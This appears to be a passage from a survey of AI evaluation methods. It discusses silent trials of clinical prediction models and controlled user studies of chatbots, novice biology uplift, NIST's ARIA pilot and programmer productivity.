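In a silent trial, the system processes new cases as they arrive, in the place where people will later use it. This avoids the two main sources of error in replay, which are outdated conversations and an imperfect copy of the product. All the inputs are real, so they also give a model little evidence that it is being tested.

Suppose a hospital silently tests a model that predicts which patients will catch an infection during their stay. The software calculates a risk score for each patient every day, and researchers later compare the scores with who became infected. They have to hide the scores from staff, because a doctor who saw a high one might change the patient's treatment and thereby change the outcome. They also need to set the alarm threshold in advance. If they chose it afterwards, they could pick whichever value happened to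 work best for these patients.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a silent trial at the University of Michigan. For almost a year, a model scored patients' risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals. The researchers set a threshold that only the top 5% of scores had exceeded two years earlier. Of the patients above it, 2.6% became infected, compared with 0.7% of all patients. The trial covered 26,864 hospital stays but included only 188 infections, so a silent trial of a rare outcome has to be long or very large.

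### The kidney model that failed on a file format

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. In some infants it goes away by itself, while others have an obstruction and need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans for years and sometimes use painful tests. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children of a model that predicts from an ultrasound scan whether a child will need surgery.

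The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and set aside a random fifth for testing. The model's AUROC on that fifth was 0.90. From August to December 2020, they ran it on new patients' scans without showing the predictions to the clinical team. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, and its AUROC on these 523 scans from 150 children was 0.50, no better than chance.

The team suspected several causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. They first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Blanking out the age raised it to 0.57 and blanking out the side to 0.54, so neither age nor side explained much of the failure.

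Then the team noticed that the original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Saving an image as a JPEG slightly changes its pixels, and the model had learned only from images with these changes. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.84 for the version that used only images and 0.85 for the version that also used age and side. The table shows the results for the image-only version, except in the third row.

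| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged (sensitivity) | Other kidneys passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with images saved as jpegs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The team needed a second silent trial because it had tried several repairs on the first trial's data and kept the one that worked. The second trial covered 711 new scans from 202 children, and the AUROC was 0.92, or 0.91 with age and side. By then the team had also retrained the model on the cases from the first trial, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the additional data.

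The final AUROC was slightly higher than on the old records, but the specificity was much lower, which is possible because only specificity depends on the alarm threshold. Kwong and colleagues had set the threshold to catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys, since missing one could seriously harm a child. In the second trial, the model caught 99%, which suggests that its scores were higher on the new cases and the threshold was too low for them. The model would have flagged about 74 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and about 305 of the 636 others, so four out of five alarms would have been false. The hospital could raise the threshold, but it would need more new cases to check the result.

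The researchers also checked the model for bias. Specificity was 48% for children with swelling only on the left, but the researchers said it was above 50% in every group of patients and concluded from this that every group would benefit. The model caught all the obstructed kidneys in girls, but there were only six such scans. By the exact formula for small samples, it could still miss up to 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls.

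Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, attribute the original failure to a combination of age, side and file format. They argue that the team could have saved time by comparing the old and new patients before the trial. The results above suggest that comparing the files would have been more useful.

### Why live data differ from stored data

Most data faults are harder to spot than one that makes a model flag every kidney, but the Michigan team found a way to measure their effect. It had old data from 2019–20, taken from the hospital's research database, and live data from the silent trial in 2020–21. After the trial, it extracted the silent-trial patients' data again, this time from the research database. This third dataset differs from the live data only in how the data reached the model, and from the old data only in when the patients were in hospital. Williams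 and colleagues used the same logic when they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations.

The AUROC was 0.778 on the old data, 0.767 in the silent trial and 0.783 on the re-extracted data. The passage of time therefore improved the ranking of patients by 0.005, while the live data feed worsened it by 0.016. Ötles and colleagues conclude that the data feed was the main cause of the decline. However, the total decline of 0.011 has a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so the AUROC may not have declined at all.

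Their conclusion also doesn't hold for the accuracy of the risk scores as probabilities. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 otherwise), where lower is better. The score was 0.163 on the old data, 0.186 on the re-extracted data and 0.189 in the silent trial, so almost all of the deterioration came from the passage of time.

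Live and stored data differ partly because staff enter information late. For example, a nurse might take a patient's temperature at 8 a.m. and enter it at 3 p.m., marked as 8 a.m. A researcher who later tests a model on the stored record would assume the temperature was available from 8 a.m. Of the 8,070 inputs to the Michigan model, 77% differed at least once between the live and stored versions, although only 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. Medication history mattered most. Some medication records took up to a week to reach the research database, so the team filled the gap from another source. In an analysis of the first half of the trial, replacing the live medication history with the stored version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

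The live system also produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days because of problems outside the team's control. In 46 hospital stays, risk scores from the live and stored data differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of these stays included many days when the system had failed. A hospital that relied on the scores would need a plan for days when the system fails.

In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) report running 12 models silently at Stanford for five weeks. Each model predicted whether the result of a particular blood test would be abnormal, with the aim of avoiding unnecessary tests. The model ran when a doctor clicked to order the test. All 12 models had lower AUROC scores in the silent trial than on old records, by between 0.01 and 0.08. Possible reasons include changes in patients since 2021, when the old records ended, and data that were missing when the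 model needed them. The models did better when more of their inputs were available. Corbin and colleagues recommend using silent trial results, where possible, to make the final decision on whether to deploy a model.

They add that silent trials can reveal mistakes in how researchers selected the old cases. For example, developers might test a model only on patients who stayed at least three days, even though it makes its prediction on admission. Nobody knows at that point who will stay that long, so the live model will also have to score patients who go home the next morning.

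The frequency of the outcome can also change. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports on a model that analyzed chest X-rays silently in May and June 2020. Patients deteriorated within four days after 10.1% of these X-rays, compared with 20.3% in the old test set. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate and clears 80% of the others. About half of its alarms would be right at the old rate, but fewer than a third at the new one, even though the model would still distinguish the two groups equally well.

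Performance doesn't always fall much on live data. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in two emergency departments. The tool caught 72.1% of cases in old records and 70.8% in live use, and the share of its alarms that were correct rose slightly. This may not have been a silent trial, since the software could alert nurses.

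### Declines that are harder to explain

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently tested a model that uses a child's first day in the heart unit to predict whether the child will stay more than three days. It ran on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 88% on old records and 77.6% in the silent trial. The paper describes the silent results as consistent with the earlier test, but the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%.

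Part of the decline came from a change in the mix of patients. The model was worse at recognising short stays, which made up 27% of the old test cases and, judging by the published rates, about 37% of the new ones. That change alone would have lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. The rest of the decline came from lower accuracy on both kinds of stay. The model recognised 70% of short stays, down from 79%, and 82% of long ones, down from 91%.

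One possible cause is the timing of the diagnosis codes. Rigny and colleagues assumed that the hospital already had each child's initial codes on the first day, because doctors elsewhere had usually made a diagnosis before referring the child. If staff added some codes later, the test on old records gave the model information it would not have had in time. Extracting the silent-trial data again, as in Michigan, could show whether this happened.

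The scores from a silent trial in Boston are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that reads the notes of patients receiving immunotherapy for cancer. These drugs can make the immune system attack healthy organs, and the evidence is often hard to find in the notes. The agent looks for six such side effects, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart muscle. For each, it records whether the problem is current or past, how severe it is, whether the clinician attributes it to the drug, and how certain the clinician is. It runs the language model GPT-4.1-mini three times to detect and grade each side effect, and another agent settles disagreements.

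In the first phase, the researchers tested the system on 263 old notes. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found. A perfect system scores 1. This system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects but only 0.66 for grading their severity.

The second phase was a silent trial on 884 new notes from May to July 2025. The F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The score for current side effects was 20 points lower than in the first phase, but the two phases defined the score differently. On the old notes, Gallifant and colleagues averaged the F1 for notes with a side effect and the F1 for notes without it. This can make a score much higher. If 50 of 1,000 notes mention a side effect, and a system finds 40 of them with 10 false alarms, its F1 is 0.80 for the notes with the side effect and 0.99 for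 the rest, so the average is 0.89. For the silent phase, the researchers combined yes-or-no versions of the labels for severity, blame and certainty into a single score.

The researchers believe the decline is real and attribute it to new note templates, different ways of writing and a wider range of patients. This explanation is plausible, since the old notes went back as far as 2015, but the researchers did not measure the effect of each cause. The most useful result of the silent trial may be that the system's severity grades matched a human reviewer's in 62% of the notes.

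In the third phase, 17 research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's suggestions and some without, in random order. With suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes on which a reviewer graded all six current side effects correctly rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. Fifteen of the 17 preferred working with the system.

The staff also agreed with one another much more often. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement on severity grades rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. But the accuracy of individual severity labels rose only from 80.0% to 84.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who copy the same suggestion will agree with one another whether or not it is right. The researchers say their study could not separate the benefits of consistency from the effects of uncritical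 copying.

The third phase also used notes from the old collection, on which the system had done well, so it doesn't show how staff would cope with the 2025 notes, where the system probably made more mistakes. None of the phases measured whether patients were better off.

### What silent trials measure and what they leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University, looked for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. It found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. Nearly all of those 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC or the share of alarms that were correct. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was happening to patients in the clinic, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked. The studies also reported relatively little about how people would work with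 the system or what staff and patients thought of it.

The Toronto team went further than most in this respect. It measured how long a clinician would need to get a prediction (less than a minute on average) and surveyed families. Of the 44 people who answered, 34 said their highest priority was knowing whether their child would need surgery. About two thirds supported using AI in their care, while some of the others feared it would replace their contact with the doctor.

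Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote both the review and the Toronto study, wants the trials to become mandatory when hospitals adopt AI tools. She has a good case, since many hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers found that it predicted sepsis poorly. But unless the rule specified what to measure, a hospital could comply by running a model for a month and publishing its AUROC.

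Computing is usually a small part of the cost. Stanford paid less than $300 for cloud services during its five-week trial of 12 models, and the Boston team paid about $18.50 to process its 884 notes. The greater expense is the staff who connect the software to the hospital's records and establish the correct answers, which in Boston required people to read every note.

Even a thorough silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the output. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI* that it can test a system's speed, reliability and compatibility with hospital data, but not whether the system will reduce workload or change decisions. In Toronto, the researchers could count the false alarms that surgeons would have received, but couldn't tell whether surgeons would have started to ignore the alarms or whether some would have operated on children who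 didn't need it. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, therefore put silent trials in a separate category from the monitoring of systems that already guide care, so that readers don't confuse the two.

An accurate prediction may also be of little use to the people who receive it. At Great Ormond Street, the researchers separately tested a feature that showed doctors three similar past cases for each of 25 intensive care patients. The doctors rated its usefulness at 4.2 out of 10 on average. Rigny and colleagues consider this a good result because, they argue, a very high score would have meant the doctors already knew the information. A more natural reading is that the doctors found the feature only moderately useful, which a silent trial of its accuracy could not have revealed.

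A silent trial of a chatbot shows only single replies, as a replay does, because users never see the new model's answers and can't respond to them. An agent that takes actions is even harder to test silently. The Boston agent only read notes and filled in labels, but if an agent books appointments, the hospital has to block the bookings, and then nobody can observe what the agent would have done after a successful one.

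### When treatment changes the outcome

A silent trial compares predictions with what happened under existing care, which may differ from what would happen if doctors followed the predictions. Suppose a hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and most of them recover as a result. A model could learn that asthma patients have a low risk of dying. It would do well in a silent trial because the hospital would continue to give these patients intensive care. If doctors then relied on the low risk scores and kept these patients on an ordinary ward, some could die.

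A model can also look worse than it is when doctors respond correctly to its warnings. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate under existing care, and that a model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. In a silent trial, 40% of its alarms are right, and it catches 80% of the cases. The hospital then shows the alarms to doctors, whose treatment prevents half of the 80 from deteriorating. Now only 40 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorate, so 20% of the alarms look right. The model also appears to catch only 67% of cases, since 20 of the 60 patients who still deteriorate were never flagged. Someone who looked only at these figures might switch off a system that had helped prevent 40 cases. If developers retrained the model on the new records, it could learn to classify patients like those the doctors saved as not at risk.

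Predictions can also influence the outcomes used to test them. In Toronto, the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions and operated on more of the children whom the model had flagged, the model would have appeared more accurate, even if some of the operations were unnecessary. The silent trial prevented this by hiding the predictions from the surgeons. But whether a child had surgery still depended on the surgeons' judgement and the family's wishes, so the model was partly predicting what surgeons would do.

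A silent trial may be the last chance to check some predictions, because acting on them can prevent the outcome from being observed. The Stanford models were meant to discourage blood tests with predictable results. During the silent trial, doctors still ordered these tests, so the researchers could check every prediction. Once doctors start to cancel tests on the models' advice, there are no results from the cancelled tests to show whether the advice was right.

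Even in a silent trial, researchers learn the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to examine. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Only an echocardiogram, a more expensive ultrasound scan, can confirm the disease, and doctors order one mainly when they suspect a problem. The disease is relatively common in these patients, so a high share of the model's alarms will be right. If the hospital later uses the model to screen everyone who has an electrocardiogram, that share could be much lower.

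To find out whether a model improves patients' health, researchers have to let it influence care and compare the results with those of care it did not influence. The Stanford software can set up this comparison by randomizing whether a doctor sees the model's output, but the trial is then no longer silent for the patients whose doctors see it.

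## Controlled studies with people using the system

Unlike a silent trial, a user study shows how people respond to the system's output. Because the cases are usually invented, a wrong answer can mislead participants without harming their health or causing them to lose benefits. Researchers can tell whether the system helps by randomly assigning some participants to work without it. In medicine, biology and programming, such studies have given less favourable results than benchmarks suggested.

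### Asking a chatbot what is wrong

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do when they feel ill. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

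The 1,298 participants were adults living in the UK, and each played the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 answers from each of the four groups.

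When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. With every model, people using it named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

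The difference between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy fell when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. If a model lists five conditions, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being right, at least one will be right 87% of the time. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a response is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. On that task, accuracy fell by about 13 points, and Llama 3's users did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 alone. The scoring rule doesn't explain why chatbot users did no better than people without a chatbot.

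### Where the information was lost

To see what went wrong, the researchers checked whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in each conversation.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant | Best response chosen by the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
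| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with gallstones, for example, did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

A small omission by a participant could affect the advice they received. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. Bean and colleagues present the two answers as an example of inconsistent advice, but GPT-4o may have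 responded sensibly to the difference. If so, its mistake was not asking the first participant how the headache began.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. A benchmark that scores the model's reply would not detect this problem, because the reply often included the right condition.

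Participants were also poor judges of how useful the chatbot was. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues next checked whether testing the models alone would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA exam questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, and they almost always scored higher than the people using them did on the scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of participants got the corresponding scenario right. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did.

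This is good evidence that passing an exam is not enough, but weaker evidence that exam scores have no predictive value. The exam had only six questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so a single question could change a score by 10 points or more, and that noise could hide a real relationship. The comparison also concerned which scenarios people found difficult, and three models were too few to show whether a model with better exam scores generally helps people more.

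The second cheap test used GPT-4o in place of the human participants. In each of 300 conversations, it read the scenario and asked one of the three chatbots for help before giving its answer. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, roughly midway between the models alone and real people. They chose the best response 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models alone. The simulation therefore reproduced part of the drop in accuracy with real people for naming conditions, but none of the drop for choosing a response.

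The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. Simulated and human results were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a response. With GPT-4o as the adviser, people scored about 10 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 30 points higher. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best response or none did, whereas real people gave varied answers to the same scenario.

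Newer simulations try to make the patients less articulate. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient that can be forgetful, anxious, rambling, embarrassed, confused by medical terms or convinced by something it read online. A second program checks every statement against the patient's medical record, so a forgetful patient may be vague about when the chest pain started but can't invent a pain in the leg. In the main test, each patient had two of these difficulties, which reduced the diagnostic accuracy of seven open-weight models by 15 to 25 percentage points and made the conversations 34% to 55% longer.

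A physician and a nurse rated VeriSim's conversations as realistic. This is a weaker check than Bean and colleagues made, because a conversation can seem realistic without predicting how real patients will fare with the same case. VeriSim also ends with the model's diagnosis, so it can show what happens when patients leave out information, but not when they misunderstand or ignore the answer.

### Newer medical systems

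The three models in the study by Bean and colleagues date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*, and it summarises the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

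*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced MAI-DxO, describes how such a test can work. The system starts with a short summary, and a "gatekeeper" model that holds the rest of the case reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. This tests whether the system asks for the facts it needs, such as when a pain began, a skill GPT-4o seems to have lacked in the headache conversation. But unlike a patient, the gatekeeper has the full record and doesn't forget, panic or misread the question, and nobody has to act on the diagnosis. Because Microsoft tested AI without patients, its results don't show whether people who use a newer system at home would make better decisions.

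The physicians' results also depended on how they were tested. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), King and Nori reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The physicians worked without reference materials, which probably widened the gap.

Newer models could do better with the public if they ask more questions. When Vals AI let models search the web and question benefit claimants, the models' average score nearly doubled. But better questions would do little for people who receive a correct suggestion and then choose a different one. Repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with current models could measure both effects, and it need not be expensive, since they paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. They have published their scenarios, but a new team would do better to write its own,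 in case newer models were trained on the published ones.

### One application, three kinds of test

Bean and colleagues compared a user study with other tests of the same models, and NIST built this kind of comparison into its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot of the programme, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested each application with fixed prompts, with red teamers who tried to make it break its rules, and with ordinary users who chatted with it for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

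The applications in the ARIA pilot discussed TV series without giving away the plot, planned meals around people's diets, or planned trips. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that each of these harmless tasks stood in for a more serious risk. Withholding a plot twist, for example, represented withholding information about dangerous biological materials. Using harmless tasks protects the testers, but it weakens the conclusions about the serious risks. Developers train chatbots specifically to refuse questions about biological weapons, so a chatbot that reveals a plot twist may still refuse those questions.

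Experts labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and ordinary users gave their own ratings. NIST converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk that the application does not work as intended. It combined the results for each kind of test and took the highest of the three scores as the overall score. The results for three of the applications were:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users | Overall score |
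|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The fixed prompts made the meal planner look much riskier than the tests with people did, but gave the other two applications their lowest scores. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest three explanations for the meal planner's result: users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, the application may have handled automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled normal use.

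The detailed scores help to separate these explanations. Experts also labelled the ordinary users' conversations with the meal planner and gave them a score of 3.56, while the users gave 2.03. So users were more lenient than experts, but even the experts found far less wrong with these conversations than with the fixed prompts. Most of the difference must therefore come from the prompts, from how NIST ran them or from chance. Some of the prompts that NIST (2025) published are odd. One asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", and others begin with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", which make sense only as part of a longer conversation. There were also very few prompts, as Greenberg and colleagues point out.

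Ordinary users rated the TV guide more harshly than the experts did, with a score of 5.00 compared with 3.58. The users' score was the median of their answers to five questions, and they were mainly dissatisfied because they found the application unhelpful and incomplete. Their risk score for whether it had revealed spoilers was zero, but someone who saw only the 5.00 might think they had found spoilers.

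NIST warns against comparing the three applications. Each did a different job, so a score of 4 for a trip planner doesn't mean the same as a 4 for a TV guide. The scores also come without margins of error, although only 19 ordinary users and 51 red teamers provided ratings. Taking the highest of three scores also tends to overstate the result. If an application's true score is 3 on every test, and each measured score is equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest of the three will be above 3 seven times out of eight.

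NIST also decided only after the tests which questions should count towards the score. In future evaluations, it planned to choose them beforehand, calculate margins of error and possibly give some questions more weight. In September 2026 NIST followed its pilot of seven applications with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, a guide to planning ARIA-style evaluations that sets out their components. An evaluator who follows it would still have to give competing applications the same task before ranking them.

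### Novices in a biology laboratory

User studies can also measure a dangerous ability, as long as the participants can't cause harm. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site and several partners ran a study to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

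In one study, researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks without guidance from staff. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

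The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

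An unplanned analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped beginners a little, and a large effect on a typical task is unlikely but not impossible.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered biology benchmark questions on a computer, with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper describes those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of virology knowledge, accuracy was 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. People with AI often did about as well as the models alone, or better.

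That last result is the opposite of what Bean and colleagues found with patients. A likely reason is that a benchmark question contains all the information the model needs, so a beginner can copy it into the chat. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, and a beginner in a laboratory has to notice what has gone wrong and describe it. In Hong's trial, people in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Since the two biology studies had different participants and tasks, the difference between 3.4 and 1.4 is only a rough guide to how much benchmarks overstate the help beginners get.

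The trial also does not show that companies were wrong to add safeguards in 2025. It tested beginners who worked alone, while a real attacker might have training, helpers or more time. The models have also changed. GPT-5 became available to participants only 15 days before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology systems released since then make fewer errors, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A company needs a new trial to find out how much its late-2026 model would help a beginner.

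### Programmers who felt faster

The best-known disagreement between benchmarks and a user study is about programming. In early 2025, when models were doing well on programming benchmarks, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, tested whether they made experienced programmers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks.

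Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and economists and machine learning experts predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, and a program scores the answers. These developers were changing projects with an average of 1.1 million lines of code, and another developer typically reviewed their work against strict standards. They already knew the code well, so they needed less help, and fewer than half had used the study's main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI slows down programmers in general. Even the size of the slowdown in this group was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

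The developers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, so a pilot that relied on their impressions would have recorded a success. The outcomes measured in the Los Angeles benefits pilot included satisfaction and workload, neither of which can show whether people work faster or give better advice.

The result soon became outdated. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

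One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. AI would reduce the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps that one task out of the trial, the trial will find that AI makes no difference.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they let AI agents work in the background while they did something else. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR believes that AI probably made developers faster by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

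A survey is an alternative, but it relies on the kind of judgement that proved wrong in the first trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between impressions and measurements, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The survey doesn't contradict the first trial, which measured speed rather than value, but METR suspects that the highest estimates are too high.

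### Limits of the design

METR's first trial shows how quickly a user study can become outdated even with fast publication. Others take much longer to appear.

| Study | Participants | What each person did | Data collection ended | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | Up to two medical scenarios | October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | About 37 laboratory sessions of four hours | August 2025 | February 2026 |
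| Becker and colleagues | 16 | About 15 programming tasks of two hours | June 2025 | July 2025 |

By the time the study of medical advice appeared, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and then to two later versions. A developer who wants results before a release has to run the study on the unreleased model, which outside researchers usually can't do. Having the tasks, scoring rules and participants ready in advance also helps.

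The cost depends mostly on how long people have to work. METR paid its first group $150 an hour, so the roughly 490 hours of work cost about $74,000. It paid the second group $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI. The laboratory trial needed around 22,600 hours of paid attendance, as well as equipment. An online study is much cheaper, but someone who spends a few minutes with a chatbot has little time to learn how to question it or notice that it is often wrong. In the laboratory trial, people with AI thought it less helpful in week eight than in week two, a change that a shorter study would not have shown.

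User studies are also too small to find rare failures. If a chatbot gives life-threatening advice in one of every 1,000 conversations, a study with 600 conversations per model has a 55% chance of missing it.

Payment and role-play change people's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Someone who earns £2.25 for playing a patient may put less effort into describing the symptoms than someone who is in pain. On the other hand, participants are calm and can copy from a written account of their symptoms. Bean and colleagues chose invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, but acknowledge that these leave out the stress of a real emergency. They suggest moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots succeed with the invented cases.

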